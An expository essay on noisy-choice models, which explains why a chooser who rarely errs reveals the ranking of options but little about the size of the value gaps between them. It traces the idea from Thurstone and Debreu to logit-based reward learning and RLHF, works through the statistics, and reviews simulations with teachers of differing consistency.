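# Why highly consistent human choosers reveal less about how much they value options

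## How noisy-choice models infer strength of preference from choice frequencies

Noisy-choice models are statistical models of people who do not always make the same choice when they face the same options. Psychologists developed them in the 1920s to measure judgments and opinions, economists use them to predict things like how commuters will travel, and AI researchers use them to work out from human choices what an AI system should aim for. The models share an assumption: people make more mistakes between options that are close in value than between options that are far apart. If that is right, the frequency of someone's mistakes is evidence about their strength of preference, meaning how much more they value one option than another, beyond which of the two they prefer. (It also follows, oddly, that someone who hardly ever errs leaves the model little to measure.)

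Suppose Maya and Tom both prefer A to B, and an observer offers each of them the pair a hundred times, spaced out so that neither remembers earlier answers. Maya takes A 60 times and B 40 times, while Tom takes A every time. The observer can infer from each record that the chooser prefers A, but with less confidence for Maya, since a fair coin would land heads at least 60 times in about 3% of runs of a hundred flips. Maya's choices are also close to random, which suggests that she prefers A only slightly, though the observer needs a model to put a number on that preference. Tom either has a stronger preference than Maya or is a steadier chooser, and his hundred choices alone don't show which.

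### Rankings and gaps

Ordinal information gives only the ranking of options, while cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) showed how little a ranking determines. Suppose someone ranks five options from worst to best. An economist can number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and both series predict the same choices because both give the higher number to the preferred option. Yet the gaps in the first series are all equal, while in the second the gap between the top two options is three times the gap between the bottom two. On a cardinal scale, the zero point and the unit can change, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the ratio of one gap to another stays fixed.

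Strength of preference matters when a person has to give up one good thing for another. For example, someone looking for a flat prefers a garden to no garden and a short commute to a long one, but has to choose between a flat with a garden and a long commute and a flat with a short commute and no garden. Those two rankings are not enough to determine which flat to take. If the garden and the commute contribute separately to the value of a flat, the choice depends on whether having a garden adds more value than having a short commute.

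That argument holds only for a fixed set of options. When quantities vary continuously and an observer can ask about any combination, a ranking of the combinations is enough to find the rate at which the person would give up one good for the other. The observer lengthens the commute minute by minute until the person no longer cares which flat they get. Hicks and Allen called this rate the marginal rate of substitution and built their theory on it. They defined it, without measuring utility, as the quantity of one good that would exactly compensate for losing a little of another. Cardinal information is needed when the available data are rankings of a few given options and someone wants to use them to decide a tradeoff that the person was never asked about.

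### The logit formula and its inversion

A random-utility model adds a random disturbance to the value of each option every time a person chooses, and the person takes whichever option then appears to be worth more. Suppose the person values A more than B, and let Δ be the gap between the two values. The person chooses B by mistake when the disturbances favour B by more than Δ. A larger gap takes a larger disturbance to overturn, so errors become rarer as Δ grows.

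To get a formula one has to say how the disturbances vary. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper for that year's economics prize, gives the usual derivation. It draws the disturbances independently from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The difference between two such draws follows the S-shaped logistic curve, and for two options the result is the logit choice model:

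P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Here β, the consistency parameter, is inversely proportional to the spread of the disturbances. When Δ = 0, the probability is one half for any β. When Δ is positive, the probability rises towards 1 as β increases, without reaching it.

An observer usually has the opposite problem: the choices are known and the gap is not. Writing p for the probability of choosing A, the odds p/(1−p) equal exp(βΔ), and taking logarithms gives

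Δ = ln(p / (1−p)) / β

Setting β = 1 amounts to choosing a unit, and then each frequency corresponds to one gap.

| Share of choices going to A | Odds of A against B | Value gap Δ (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | about 0.4 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | about 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 4.6 |

Maya's 60% therefore becomes a gap of about 0.4. Someone who takes A 90% of the time, and whose choices are otherwise as noisy as Maya's, has a gap more than five times as large. The gap does not grow linearly with the percentage. Going from 90% to 99% adds slightly more to it than going from 50% to 90%. Tom's 100% makes the odds infinite, so the formula gives no finite gap.

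### Where the idea came from

The method predates its use in economics, and Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, trace it to Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In such an experiment, someone lifts the same two weights many times and says each time which is heavier. The experimenter builds a scale of felt heaviness from how often the person notices the difference.

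In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone showed, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to scale things like handwriting and children's drawings, which, unlike weights, have no physical scale to check the answers against. People give different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions, so Thurstone concluded that the impression each specimen makes must fluctuate. He defined the scale so that these fluctuations form a normal distribution, which lets the distance between two specimens be calculated from the proportion of judgments favouring one over the other. In the simplest case, where all specimens fluctuate equally, the distance is 1.41 times the normal deviate for that proportion (the number of standard deviations that cuts off that share of a bell curve). A 60% split gives a distance of 0.36 and a 90% split gives 1.81, measured in standard deviations of a single specimen's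 fluctuation.

These numbers have a different unit from the logit ones, so the useful comparison is between ratios. Going from 60% to 90% multiplies the distance by 5.1 under Thurstone's formula and by 5.4 under the logit formula, while going from 60% to 99% multiplies it by 9.2 and 11.3. Near the extremes, the inferred distance depends more on which noise distribution the analyst has assumed. Thurstone accepted that the scale was "at best an artificial construct", and soon moved from handwriting to preferences. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he applied the same law to people's attitudes towards nationalities as a deliberately severe test of it.

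Economists were meanwhile moving the other way, toward ordinalism. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) breaks the ordinalism of the 1930s into three claims: utility numbers only represent preferences, preferences only rank options, and an observer can use choices only to learn the ranking. Hicks and Allen's argument works for a consumer who has a settled ranking and always acts on it. It does not cover a consumer who chooses A on 60 days out of 100. By the 1950s experimenters had recorded many such people. One could dismiss their inconsistencies as mistakes or count each reversal as a sign of indifference, though Davidson and Marschak expected the second approach to make indifference "all-pervasive". They proposed putting the probabilities of choice into the theory.

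*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) gives the economist Gerard Debreu's 1958 definition of a utility function. The function assigns a number u to each option so that a person chooses a over b with higher probability than c over d if and only if u(a) − u(b) is larger than u(c) − u(d). The definition does not assume a logistic or normal curve. If someone takes B over A 60% of the time and C over B 60% of the time, the two utility gaps must be equal, so the gap from A to C is twice as large as either. With a rich enough set of options, an observer can measure the whole scale by laying equal gaps end to end.

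The main requirement for that to work is that the frequencies satisfy what Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition: if a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d, they must also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. Debreu proved that this condition is enough for a utility function to exist if the probabilities vary continuously and the options are dense enough to produce every intermediate probability. The function is cardinal, meaning that only its zero and unit are arbitrary. Davidson and Marschak's version also requires every probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes Tom.

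A year after Debreu, the psychologist Duncan Luce published a model that assigns each option a positive weight and makes the probability of choosing it proportional to that weight. If A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, the person chooses A three times out of four. Writing each weight as exp(β × value) turns this rule into the logit formula, so the two models are equivalent. Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 prize, made the formula practical for economists in the 1970s. In a later recollection in Access Magazine, he credited the psychological work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

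McFadden also changed what the randomness meant. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that the psychologists treated the individual's own behaviour as probabilistic. In McFadden's model, each individual chooses without error, and the random term covers tastes and circumstances that the analyst cannot observe. This changes what a choice frequency measures. If 60% of a city's commuters take the bus, every commuter may be wavering, or 60% may firmly prefer the bus and 40% firmly prefer the car. The formula fits both cases equally well. An analyst can conclude that anyone's preference is weak only by observing repeated choices by the same person, or by assuming that people differ only by noise around a common value.

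### What the formula commits its user to

Gaps on a single scale add up. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, the gap from A to C is about 2, and the formula predicts that they choose A over C about 88% of the time. The statistician Leonard Savage doubted that people's choices follow this pattern, and gave Luce a counterexample in a letter, which Baccelli and Mongin retell. A boy can hardly decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, but leans slightly towards the pony. He can also hardly decide between the pony and a better bicycle, but leans slightly towards the bicycle. He chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If each slight leaning means a 55% chance of choosing that option, the logit formula predicts that he chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one only about 60% of the time, when in fact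 he does so always or nearly always.

The example is a weaker objection to Debreu's definition when the three presents are the only options. Davidson and Marschak prove that a utility function exists for three options as long as the probability for the outer pair is at least as high as for either inner pair, and the boy's choices meet that condition. But we still can't infer a particular size of gap from a particular percentage, and the inversion formula depends on that inference.

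Baccelli and Mongin have a more general doubt, because the axioms behind these theorems concern frequencies of choice and do not refer to one preference being stronger than another. Frequencies may well yield a consistent set of utility differences, but Baccelli and Mongin think the theorems do not support calling those differences strengths of preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that one can use the models without interpreting the differences this way, but they favour the literal reading on experimental grounds. The models assume that people's errors track differences in value, so experiments are needed to test whether they do.

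### Reward learning and the meaning of β

Reward learning uses the same formula to infer, from human choices or behaviour, a numerical goal for an AI system to pursue. For example, a person chooses between two robot movements or two written answers. Each option's reward serves as its value in the formula, and the learning algorithm looks for a reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Researchers in this field call the formula Bradley–Terry or Boltzmann-rational, and often call β "rationality".

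The logit rule also has a justification that does not rely on Gumbel distributions. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available option on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that shortfall. The logit pattern has the highest entropy of these, meaning that it adds the least further information. A smaller average shortfall corresponds to a higher β.

β thus describes how closely choices follow values. At 0 the person chooses at random whatever the options are, and at infinity they never choose the worse one. Choice frequencies by themselves reveal only the product βΔ. Someone who picks A 90% of the time might have a gap of 2.2 and a β of 1, or a gap of 0.44 and a β of 5. If β stays constant across one person's choices, the ratios between that person's gaps are still recoverable. Comparing gaps across people, or across kinds of question, requires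 knowing how β differs between them.

Thurstone had already found this problem in judgments of quality. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, in which the perceived quality of each specimen fluctuates one and a half times as much as that of the one below it. Judges should prefer the middle specimen to the lowest 71% of the time, and the highest to the middle one also 71% of the time, even though the gap in quality between the upper two is one and a half times the gap between the lower two.

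In reward learning, β also represents expertise. Suppose the gap in value between two answers to a medical question is 1. A layperson with a β of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, while a specialist with a β of 5 picks it 99.3% of the time. The gap is the same for both people, so the difference in their choices is due entirely to β. An analyst who wrongly assumed a β of 1 for the specialist would infer a gap of 5.

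## Why a nearly error-free chooser reveals the order of options but not the gaps between them

An analyst who knows that the specialist has a β of 5 avoids that mistake, but still learns little about the gap, because the specialist rarely errs. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes two people comparing A with B, where A is worth slightly more. One is perfectly rational and always picks A, so an observer can infer that A is better, but not by how much. The other sometimes mixes up options of similar value, so they usually pick A but occasionally pick B. From those choices of B, the observer can infer that the gap is small.

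In a noisy-choice model, the size of the gap in value between two options affects only how often a person chooses the worse one. Someone who values A above B and never errs will choose A every time, whether the gap is tiny or enormous. An observer who already knows the order can predict every one of those choices, so seeing them adds no information about the size of the gap. More choices or better statistics would not help, because errors are the only evidence of its size in this model, and this person makes none.

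### The step-function limit

Suppose A is worth 1 more than B to someone, and C is worth 2 more than D. With a β of 1, the person chooses correctly 73% of the time on the first pair and 88% on the second, and fifty choices on each would usually show which gap is larger. With a β of 5, they make one error in about 150 choices on the first pair and one in about 22,000 on the second. With a β of 20, they make one error in about 485 million choices on the first pair and far fewer on the second, so in practice nobody will see a difference between the two records.

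As β goes to infinity, exp(−βΔ) shrinks to zero for any positive Δ, so the probability of choosing A goes to 1. The probability goes to 0 for any negative Δ and stays at one half when Δ = 0. The S-shaped curve becomes a step that is flat on both sides of zero, so all positive gaps produce the same data.

Barnett and colleagues use this limit in a proof about reward learning. If β is positive and finite, a learner that keeps asking for random comparisons eventually learns the true reward function. If β is infinite, two candidate reward functions that rank a pair the same way also predict the same answer, so the learner cannot use that answer to tell them apart.

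In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an observer could learn from a person's unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour. Each step in a stretch carries a reward, and the value of the stretch is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted. If the person follows the logit model with a known β, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly. If the person makes no errors, the comparisons determine only how the stretches rank, so the noisy data are strictly more informative.

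Skalse and colleagues add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Someone who presses the wrong button 5% of the time, whatever the options are, makes errors that carry no information about the size of the gaps between options. The theoretical case is still strong, because Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that logit behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about rewards than perfectly rational behaviour.

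Engineers use the same effect in dithering, which means deliberately adding noise to a signal. Suppose a device rounds every reading to the nearest whole number. A signal of 0.3 always comes out as 0. If an engineer first adds random noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the device gives 1 on 30% of readings and 0 on the rest, so the readings average 0.3.

*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar result for tables of yes/no ratings, such as thumbs up or thumbs down for songs. Without noise, very different tables of underlying opinions can produce the same ratings, even if the observer sees every entry and the opinions have a very simple structure. With suitable noise, the observer can recover the strength of the opinions, sometimes as accurately as if people had reported exact numbers. The method works because the observer knows how the noise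 is distributed. An analyst of human choices likewise needs to know β.

### How much one comparison reveals

Real people fall between β = 0 and β = ∞, and how much their choices reveal about Δ changes across that range. Suppose an observer knows β, watches a person make n independent choices between A and B, and estimates Δ from the share that went to A. The precision of that estimate depends on two quantities.

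One is the slope of the logit curve, or how much the probability p moves when the gap changes slightly. The slope is βp(1−p). The other is sampling noise: the observed share has a variance of p(1−p)/n. A steep slope makes the gap easier to read off the share, and a large variance makes it harder. Statisticians combine them into the Fisher information, which for this model is the squared slope divided by the variance of a single choice:

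I = [βp(1−p)]² / [p(1−p)] = β²p(1−p)

The standard error of the estimated gap is then roughly 1/√(nI). *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives the same expression for I and notes that I is at most β²/4, which it reaches when the two options are tied.

Now hold the gap fixed and let β rise from zero. The factor β² grows, because the choices follow the values more closely. The factor p(1−p) shrinks, because errors become rarer, and once they are rare it shrinks about as fast as exp(−βΔ). The squared term dominates at first and the exponential term dominates later. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

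βΔ(2p−1) = 2

Choices measure a given gap most precisely when βΔ ≈ 2.4. At that point p is about 0.92, so the person picks the worse option about once in twelve choices.

This result is compatible with Xing's maximum at a tie because the two hold different things fixed. If β is fixed and the observer can pick the pair, a near-tie gives the smallest standard error in absolute terms. That error may still be several times larger than the gap, since the gap is close to zero. If the observer instead wants a small error as a percentage of the gap, the best value of βΔ is again 2.4.

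The observer needs n = 100 / [(βΔ)²p(1−p)] comparisons to reduce the standard error to 10% of the gap. The table compares this number with how many are needed for a much easier goal, which is for most of the person's choices to favor the better option at least 95% of the time.

| βΔ | Share of correct choices | Comparisons to find the order | Comparisons to measure the gap | Errors expected while measuring the gap |
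|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 45 | 1,700 | 640 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 510 | 140 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 3 | 230 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 600 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 | 22,000 | 1 |

Going from 2.4 to 5 only modestly increases the number of choices the observer needs, so the argument applies only weakly to someone who is merely reliable. Going from 5 to 10 multiplies that number by more than 35. At 10, the chooser picks the less valued option only once in 22,000 choices, so the observer would have to present the same pair that many times to someone who neither remembers earlier answers nor gets bored.

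The same exponential appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models that infers rewards from people's choices between pairs of answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the error in an inferred reward is roughly the error in the estimated choice probability divided by the slope of the logistic curve. When one answer is far better than the other, the slope is close to zero, so a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the reward. In the worst case, the amount of data that earlier algorithms need grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues avoid this growth partly by replacing the answers used for comparison with better ones as training goes on, which keeps the two answers in each pair similar in quality.

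### When the standard error misleads

The figures for measuring the gap come from a large-sample approximation, which treats the estimate as normally distributed around the true value. This is reasonable when the sample contains many errors and many correct choices. At βΔ = 2.4 the observer can expect 19 errors, which is probably enough. At βΔ = 10 they can expect only one in 22,000 choices. If the person errs exactly once, the estimate of βΔ is 10.0, and if they err twice it is 9.3. If they never err, which happens in about 37% of such samples, the estimate is infinite. The 22,000 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude figure, and it is probably too low.

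Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, describes a related trap in the output of ordinary statistical software. To judge whether an estimate differs from zero, most programs divide it by its standard error. One would expect this ratio to rise as the estimate moves away from zero. In a simple logistic model it rises until the log-odds reach about 2.40, or odds of 11 to 1, and then starts to fall. (The turning point solves the same equation as the peak above, because the ratio is just the inverse of the percentage error.)

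Suppose one person picks A 92 times out of 100 and another picks it 99 times. Dividing the estimated log-odds of choosing A by its standard error gives 6.6 for the first person and 4.6 for the second, which wrongly suggests that the evidence that the second person prefers A is weaker. Yee recommends using a likelihood-ratio test instead, because its statistic keeps rising as choices become more consistent. This corrects the test of whether a preference exists, but it does not add the missing information about how strong the preference is.

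### A record with no errors

Tom, who chose A in all hundred of his comparisons, is an extreme case of the same problem. Maximum likelihood, the usual estimation method, picks the gap that makes the observed record most probable. The probability of Tom's record is p¹⁰⁰, which is under 1% if βΔ is 3, about 51% if βΔ is 5 and 99.5% if βΔ is 10. It keeps rising towards 1 as βΔ grows, without peaking, so the maximum-likelihood gap is infinite.

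Statisticians call this separation. *Bring More Data!* describes the simplest case, in which a two-by-two table of counts has an empty cell and the formula for the coefficient breaks down. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* cites Albert and Anderson's general rule that a logistic regression has finite maximum-likelihood estimates if and only if no weighted combination of the predictors sorts the outcomes perfectly. Strong effects and small samples both make separation more likely.

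Software does not always make the problem obvious. According to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, the fitting routine may run out of iterations or stop at a point that is not the maximum. Because programs use different stopping rules, they can give quite different estimates from the same separated data. An estimated gap of 18 for Tom may therefore be a product of the program's stopping rule.

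Tom's record gives some information about the size of the gap. If βΔ were below about 3.5, he would have had less than a 5% chance of choosing A a hundred times in a row, so very small gaps are implausible. But the record sets no upper limit. Another 900 choices without an error would raise the lower limit only to about 5.8, and each further tenfold increase in the number of choices would add about 2.3.

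An analyst who needs a finite estimate must add information from outside the data. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* does this by limiting the size of the coefficients. Firth's method instead adds a penalty to the likelihood, which always gives a finite estimate. For a single pair, this is equivalent to adding half a choice to each option's count. Tom's record becomes 100.5 to 0.5, giving an estimated βΔ of 5.3. Someone with a true βΔ of 8 would get the same estimate about 97% of the time, and someone with a true βΔ of 80 would get it essentially always.

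Firth's penalty is equivalent to a particular Bayesian prior, but a more familiar prior shows more easily how the estimate depends on that choice. A prior is a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes about the gap before seeing any choices. Suppose two analysts both know that β is 1 and use normal priors centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. After seeing Maya choose A 60 times out of 100, both estimate a gap of about 0.4. After seeing Tom's record, the first analyst's average estimate is 4.8 and the second's is 11.4. These estimates differ because Tom's choices rule out small gaps, but the prior almost entirely determines how likely each large gap is relative to the others. If Tom made another 900 choices without an error, the second analyst's estimate would rise only to about 13.1.

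*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that datasets for training AI systems typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers. A single comparison has a winner and no errors, so taken alone it is always a case of separation, like Tom's record. A reward model trained on such data gets finite gaps by assuming that similar answers have similar rewards, by combining comparisons that share an answer, or by penalising large rewards.

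### Limits of the argument

The calculations above assume that the observer knows β. If the observer doesn't, even the choices of a person at the 92% peak reveal only the product βΔ. This is the basis of a separate objection to using choice errors to measure importance.

The argument also applies to one pair at a time, because people are nearly error-free only on pairs whose gaps are large compared with 1/β. The specialist with a β of 5 would be at the 92% peak on a pair with a gap of about 0.48. An observer who can vary the options can learn more, even from a person who never errs, by looking for the point at which the person switches from one option to the other. Skalse and colleagues find that in some environments error-free comparisons are enough to determine all the rewards up to a common scale. The value of each stretch of behaviour is the sum of several rewards, so comparing many different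 stretches tests many different tradeoffs.

Too much noise also makes choices less informative. At β = 0 the person picks either option with equal probability, and Xing notes that such choices are as unpredictable as possible while revealing nothing about rewards. At βΔ = 0.1, measuring the gap to within 10% would take about 40,000 comparisons, more than the table lists for βΔ = 10.

The order is also much easier to learn from the consistent person. At βΔ = 5, one choice identifies the better option with over 99% reliability, while at βΔ = 0.5 the observer needs about 45 choices to reach 95%. Better statistics cannot remove this disadvantage, since Xing proves that when βΔ is small, the number of choices any method needs grows at least in proportion to 1/(βΔ)². Which person is more useful therefore depends on what the observer already knows. Barnett and colleagues calculate that an observer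 who thinks either order equally likely learns more from the person with the higher β. Once the observer is fairly sure of the order and wants to know the size of the gap, a less consistent person can be more informative. Simulations with artificial teachers show the same pattern.

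## Simulations in which noisier teachers are more informative

In a simulation, researchers can check an inferred gap between the values of A and B, because they set the values before generating the choices. They can't do this with a real person, whose values they have no way to look up. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason for studying simulated people. Another is that a programmer can set β to any number, while nobody can assign a real person a particular kind of irrationality. Their study and two later ones use artificial choosers to test whether a learner does better when the chooser makes more mistakes.

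### Behaviour that varies with what a person wants

Chan and colleagues measure how informative behaviour is by its mutual information with the reward, which is how much knowing a person's behaviour reduces an observer's uncertainty about the reward, on average. Behaviour carries information only if the person would have acted differently had they wanted something else. A perfectly rational person would often have acted the same way, because many rewards can make the same action best.

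Their proof about logit behaviour uses a simple case in which a person repeatedly chooses between two actions, one worth 0 and the other worth a whole number θ between 1 and N. The observer knows N but not θ. A rational person always takes the second action, whatever θ is, so the mutual information between the choices and θ is zero. A logit chooser takes it with a probability that is different for every θ, so an observer who knows β and this probability can calculate θ exactly, however large N is.

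Real observers have to estimate the probability from the choices they see. With a β of 1, distinguishing a θ of 10 from a θ of 11 would take several hundred thousand choices.

An observer who only wants to copy the person doesn't need to know θ, but Chan and colleagues show that this knowledge becomes necessary when circumstances change. Suppose the second action now yields θ only two times in seven and otherwise loses 1, while the first still yields 0. The second action is then better on average if θ is 3 or more, and worse if θ is 1 or 2. Someone who had seen only the rational person's earlier choices couldn't tell which action to take.

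To test the effect with limited data, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two possible actions in every state. Three of the states carried a reward, and each reward could take four values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched a simulated person take 3, 15 or 30 actions and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the correct model of that person. They scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it finally gave to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and zero means the learner is certain of the true reward.

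The simulations covered eight kinds of irrationality, including logit noise. For seven of them, the learner did better in at least one setting than it did with a perfectly rational person, given enough data. With 30 actions, a strong optimism bias gave the best results, followed by a belief that outcomes are more random than they are, and then logit noise with a β of 10. Random errors therefore helped, but less than two biases that involve no random error. The comparison also favors irrationality because it uses the best setting of each kind, and many other settings made inference worse.

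In a small grid world, a simulated person walks across ice towards one of two rewards. A rational person follows the same routes whether both rewards are worth 1 or both are worth 4. A logit chooser behaves more like the rational person when the rewards are worth 4, because a mistake then loses more reward, so the learner can use the chooser's errors to infer how large the rewards are.

In the third setting, a simulated driver tries to merge between two slower cars while keeping its speed up. The four possible rewards differ only in how heavily they weight speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans again.

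| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

A learner that gave all four rewards equal probability would score 1.386, so the driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about its reward. It merged in much the same way under all four. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

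The other two scores fit this description closely. Sorting the four rewards into two pairs would give a log loss of 0.693, and separating one reward from the other three would give 0.824. The learner apparently identified which group the driver's weight on speed belonged to, but did not narrow it down further. These drivers also made no random errors, so the driving task supports the general principle that behaviour has to vary with the reward, but provides little evidence about choice errors.

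### Learning the order first and the size later

Barnett and colleagues, who test choice errors directly, prove that their learner converges on the true reward function. The proof relies on how each answer changes the odds between the true function and a rival. The odds change more when the two functions give that answer very different probabilities. Besides the infinite β already discussed, the proof has to exclude a β of 0, at which both functions predict a coin flip and the odds never change. For any β in between, each answer favours the true function on average, and this advantage grows without limit as answers accumulate.

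That guarantee doesn't limit how many answers are needed. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the rival function puts it at 2. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 against the rival takes roughly 56 answers from a teacher with a β of 1, 170 from one with a β of 5, and 11,000 from one with a β of 10. The theorem covers all three cases because each number is finite.

Before each question, their algorithm calculates how accurate the learner's beliefs would be, on average, after an answer from each teacher, then selects the teacher with the best result. One version measures accuracy by log loss and another by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the believed weights and the true ones. Barnett and colleagues decided against a common alternative, which measures how much of the space of possible reward functions an answer eliminates. A more consistent teacher eliminates more of that space but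 may not leave the learner with more accurate beliefs.

Barnett and colleagues tried the algorithm on a simulated restaurant guide. Each restaurant has scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness, and either is or isn't vegan-friendly. The learner has to find each feature's weight, which is between −10 and 10. It can ask 21 teachers, whose β values are evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and it gets 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants. They repeated this 100 times with new weights.

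Both versions of the algorithm beat three simpler rules: always ask the most consistent teacher, ask a random teacher, and always ask a teacher with a β of 1. The β of the most informative teacher fell as the learner asked more questions. At first, the most informative teachers were consistent ones, who could show which restaurant in a pair was better. Later, noisier teachers were more informative because their errors showed how much better it was.

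This is the clearest demonstration of the effect, but the noisy teachers in this task are quite reliable judges who err mainly when two restaurants are close in value. With these ranges, the gap in value between two random restaurants has a standard deviation of about 30. Even the teacher with a β of 0.2, the noisiest apart from the one who answers at random, would pick the worse restaurant only about once in 400 times when the gap is 30.

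Because every question concerns a different pair, error-free answers about enough different tradeoffs would reveal the ratios between the three weights, but never their overall scale. Mean squared error penalises a wrong scale, so some of the algorithm's advantage may come from estimating the scale more accurately. That wouldn't improve a guide that only recommends the restaurant with the highest score.

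### Choosing which professor to ask

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the size of the gap between two options' values does change the decision. A system recommends conferences to a PhD student, who then reads a paper from the recommended conference. Papers are about applications, benchmarks or theory, and the system cannot observe how relevant each type is to the student. Each day, the system can either recommend a conference or ask a professor to compare two types of paper. The only downside of asking is that the student reads nothing that day.

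In Freedman and colleagues' example, application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The last column below shows what would happen if application papers had a relevance of 6 instead.

| Conference | Mix of papers | Expected relevance (applications worth 8) | Expected relevance (applications worth 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% applications, 20% theory | 6.6 | 5.0 |
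| ICML | 20% applications, 80% benchmarks | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% applications, 20% benchmarks, 60% theory | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The ranking of the three types is the same in both cases, but the best conference changes from ICLR to ICML. A professor who never errs would give identical answers in both, so the system could not tell which conference to recommend. ICLR is the better choice whenever the gap between applications and benchmarks is more than a third of the gap between benchmarks and theory, so the system needs only the ratio of the two gaps. It could work out this ratio from the error rates of one professor who sometimes errs on those two pairs, even without knowing the professor's β, as long as β was the same for both pairs.

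The example has three professors, with β of 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues write that it will sometimes be more informative to ask the second than the third. Their argument is sound, but neither of these professors is much use for measuring the gap in relevance between applications and benchmarks. The professor with a β of 50 would err less than once in a billion trillion comparisons, even if the gap were only 1. The professor with a β of 0.01 would prefer applications 50.75% of the time if their relevance were 8 and 50.25% of the time if it were 6. Telling those percentages apart with 95% reliability would take about 108,000 answers about that pair. The example needs a professor with an intermediate β, such as 1, who could distinguish the two cases in about 25 answers.

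Freedman and colleagues ran each of 20 versions of the task 25 times, giving the learner 1,000 days per run. Their algorithm plans several steps ahead and decides every day whether to ask a professor and which one. It earned more reward than the other algorithms and learned the relevance scores more accurately. Some of the others spent the first 50, 100 or 200 days mixing random recommendations with questions, then stopped updating their estimates. Another version of the algorithm, which could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time, usually failed to identify the best conference.

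None of this shows that the noisy professor helped. The full algorithm could have beaten the version with random professors by always asking the one with a β of 50. The experiment did not include the natural comparison, a rival that always asked that professor. Freedman and colleagues plot how often the algorithm took each action and describe it as asking sparingly at first and occasionally thereafter, but they don't report what share of the questions went to the professor with a β of 0.01. That professor's answers reveal so little that 1,000 days would have been too short for them to make much difference.

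Freedman and colleagues had the rivals with a fixed learning period learn from the professor with a β of 0.01, whose answers are almost random. Yet these rivals recommended the best conference about twice as often as an algorithm that chose conferences at random. This result is hard to explain if the professor was as noisy as stated.

A simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines used the same method, with three kinds of test as the teachers. A symptom survey had a β of 0.36 and cost $1.20, an antigen test had a β of 1.32 and cost $42, and a PCR test had a β of 2.54 and cost $62. The algorithm found the best vaccine while paying for few tests. An algorithm that vaccinated people at random without testing anyone earned slightly more reward but never learned which vaccine worked best. Here, too, the results don't show that noise helped, because the least accurate test was by far the cheapest, and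 a learner that relied on it might have been saving money.

### Estimating how consistent each teacher is

Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows every teacher's β. Freedman and colleagues propose a way to estimate it. All the teachers judge the same pair of options many times, and the learner records how often each one picks the better option. Each teacher's log-odds of doing so equal βΔ, where Δ is the gap in value between the two options. The teachers share the same values, so Δ cancels when the learner divides one teacher's log-odds by another's, leaving the ratio of their β's. For example, if one teacher picks the better option 73% of the time and another 99.3%, their log-odds are about 1 and 5, so the second teacher's β is about five times the first's. If the learner also knows Δ for that pair, it can find each β.

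This partly gets around the problem that choices reveal only the product βΔ. Once the learner knows the relative β's, it can pool answers from different teachers and recover the ratios between gaps, which are enough to choose a conference. The method requires every teacher to make some errors on the shared pair. A teacher who makes none has infinite log-odds, so the learner cannot tell how consistent they are. A suitable pair would be hard to find for the professors in the example, because options close enough for the professor with a β of 50 to confuse, perhaps 0.05 apart, would leave the professor with a β of 0.01 guessing.

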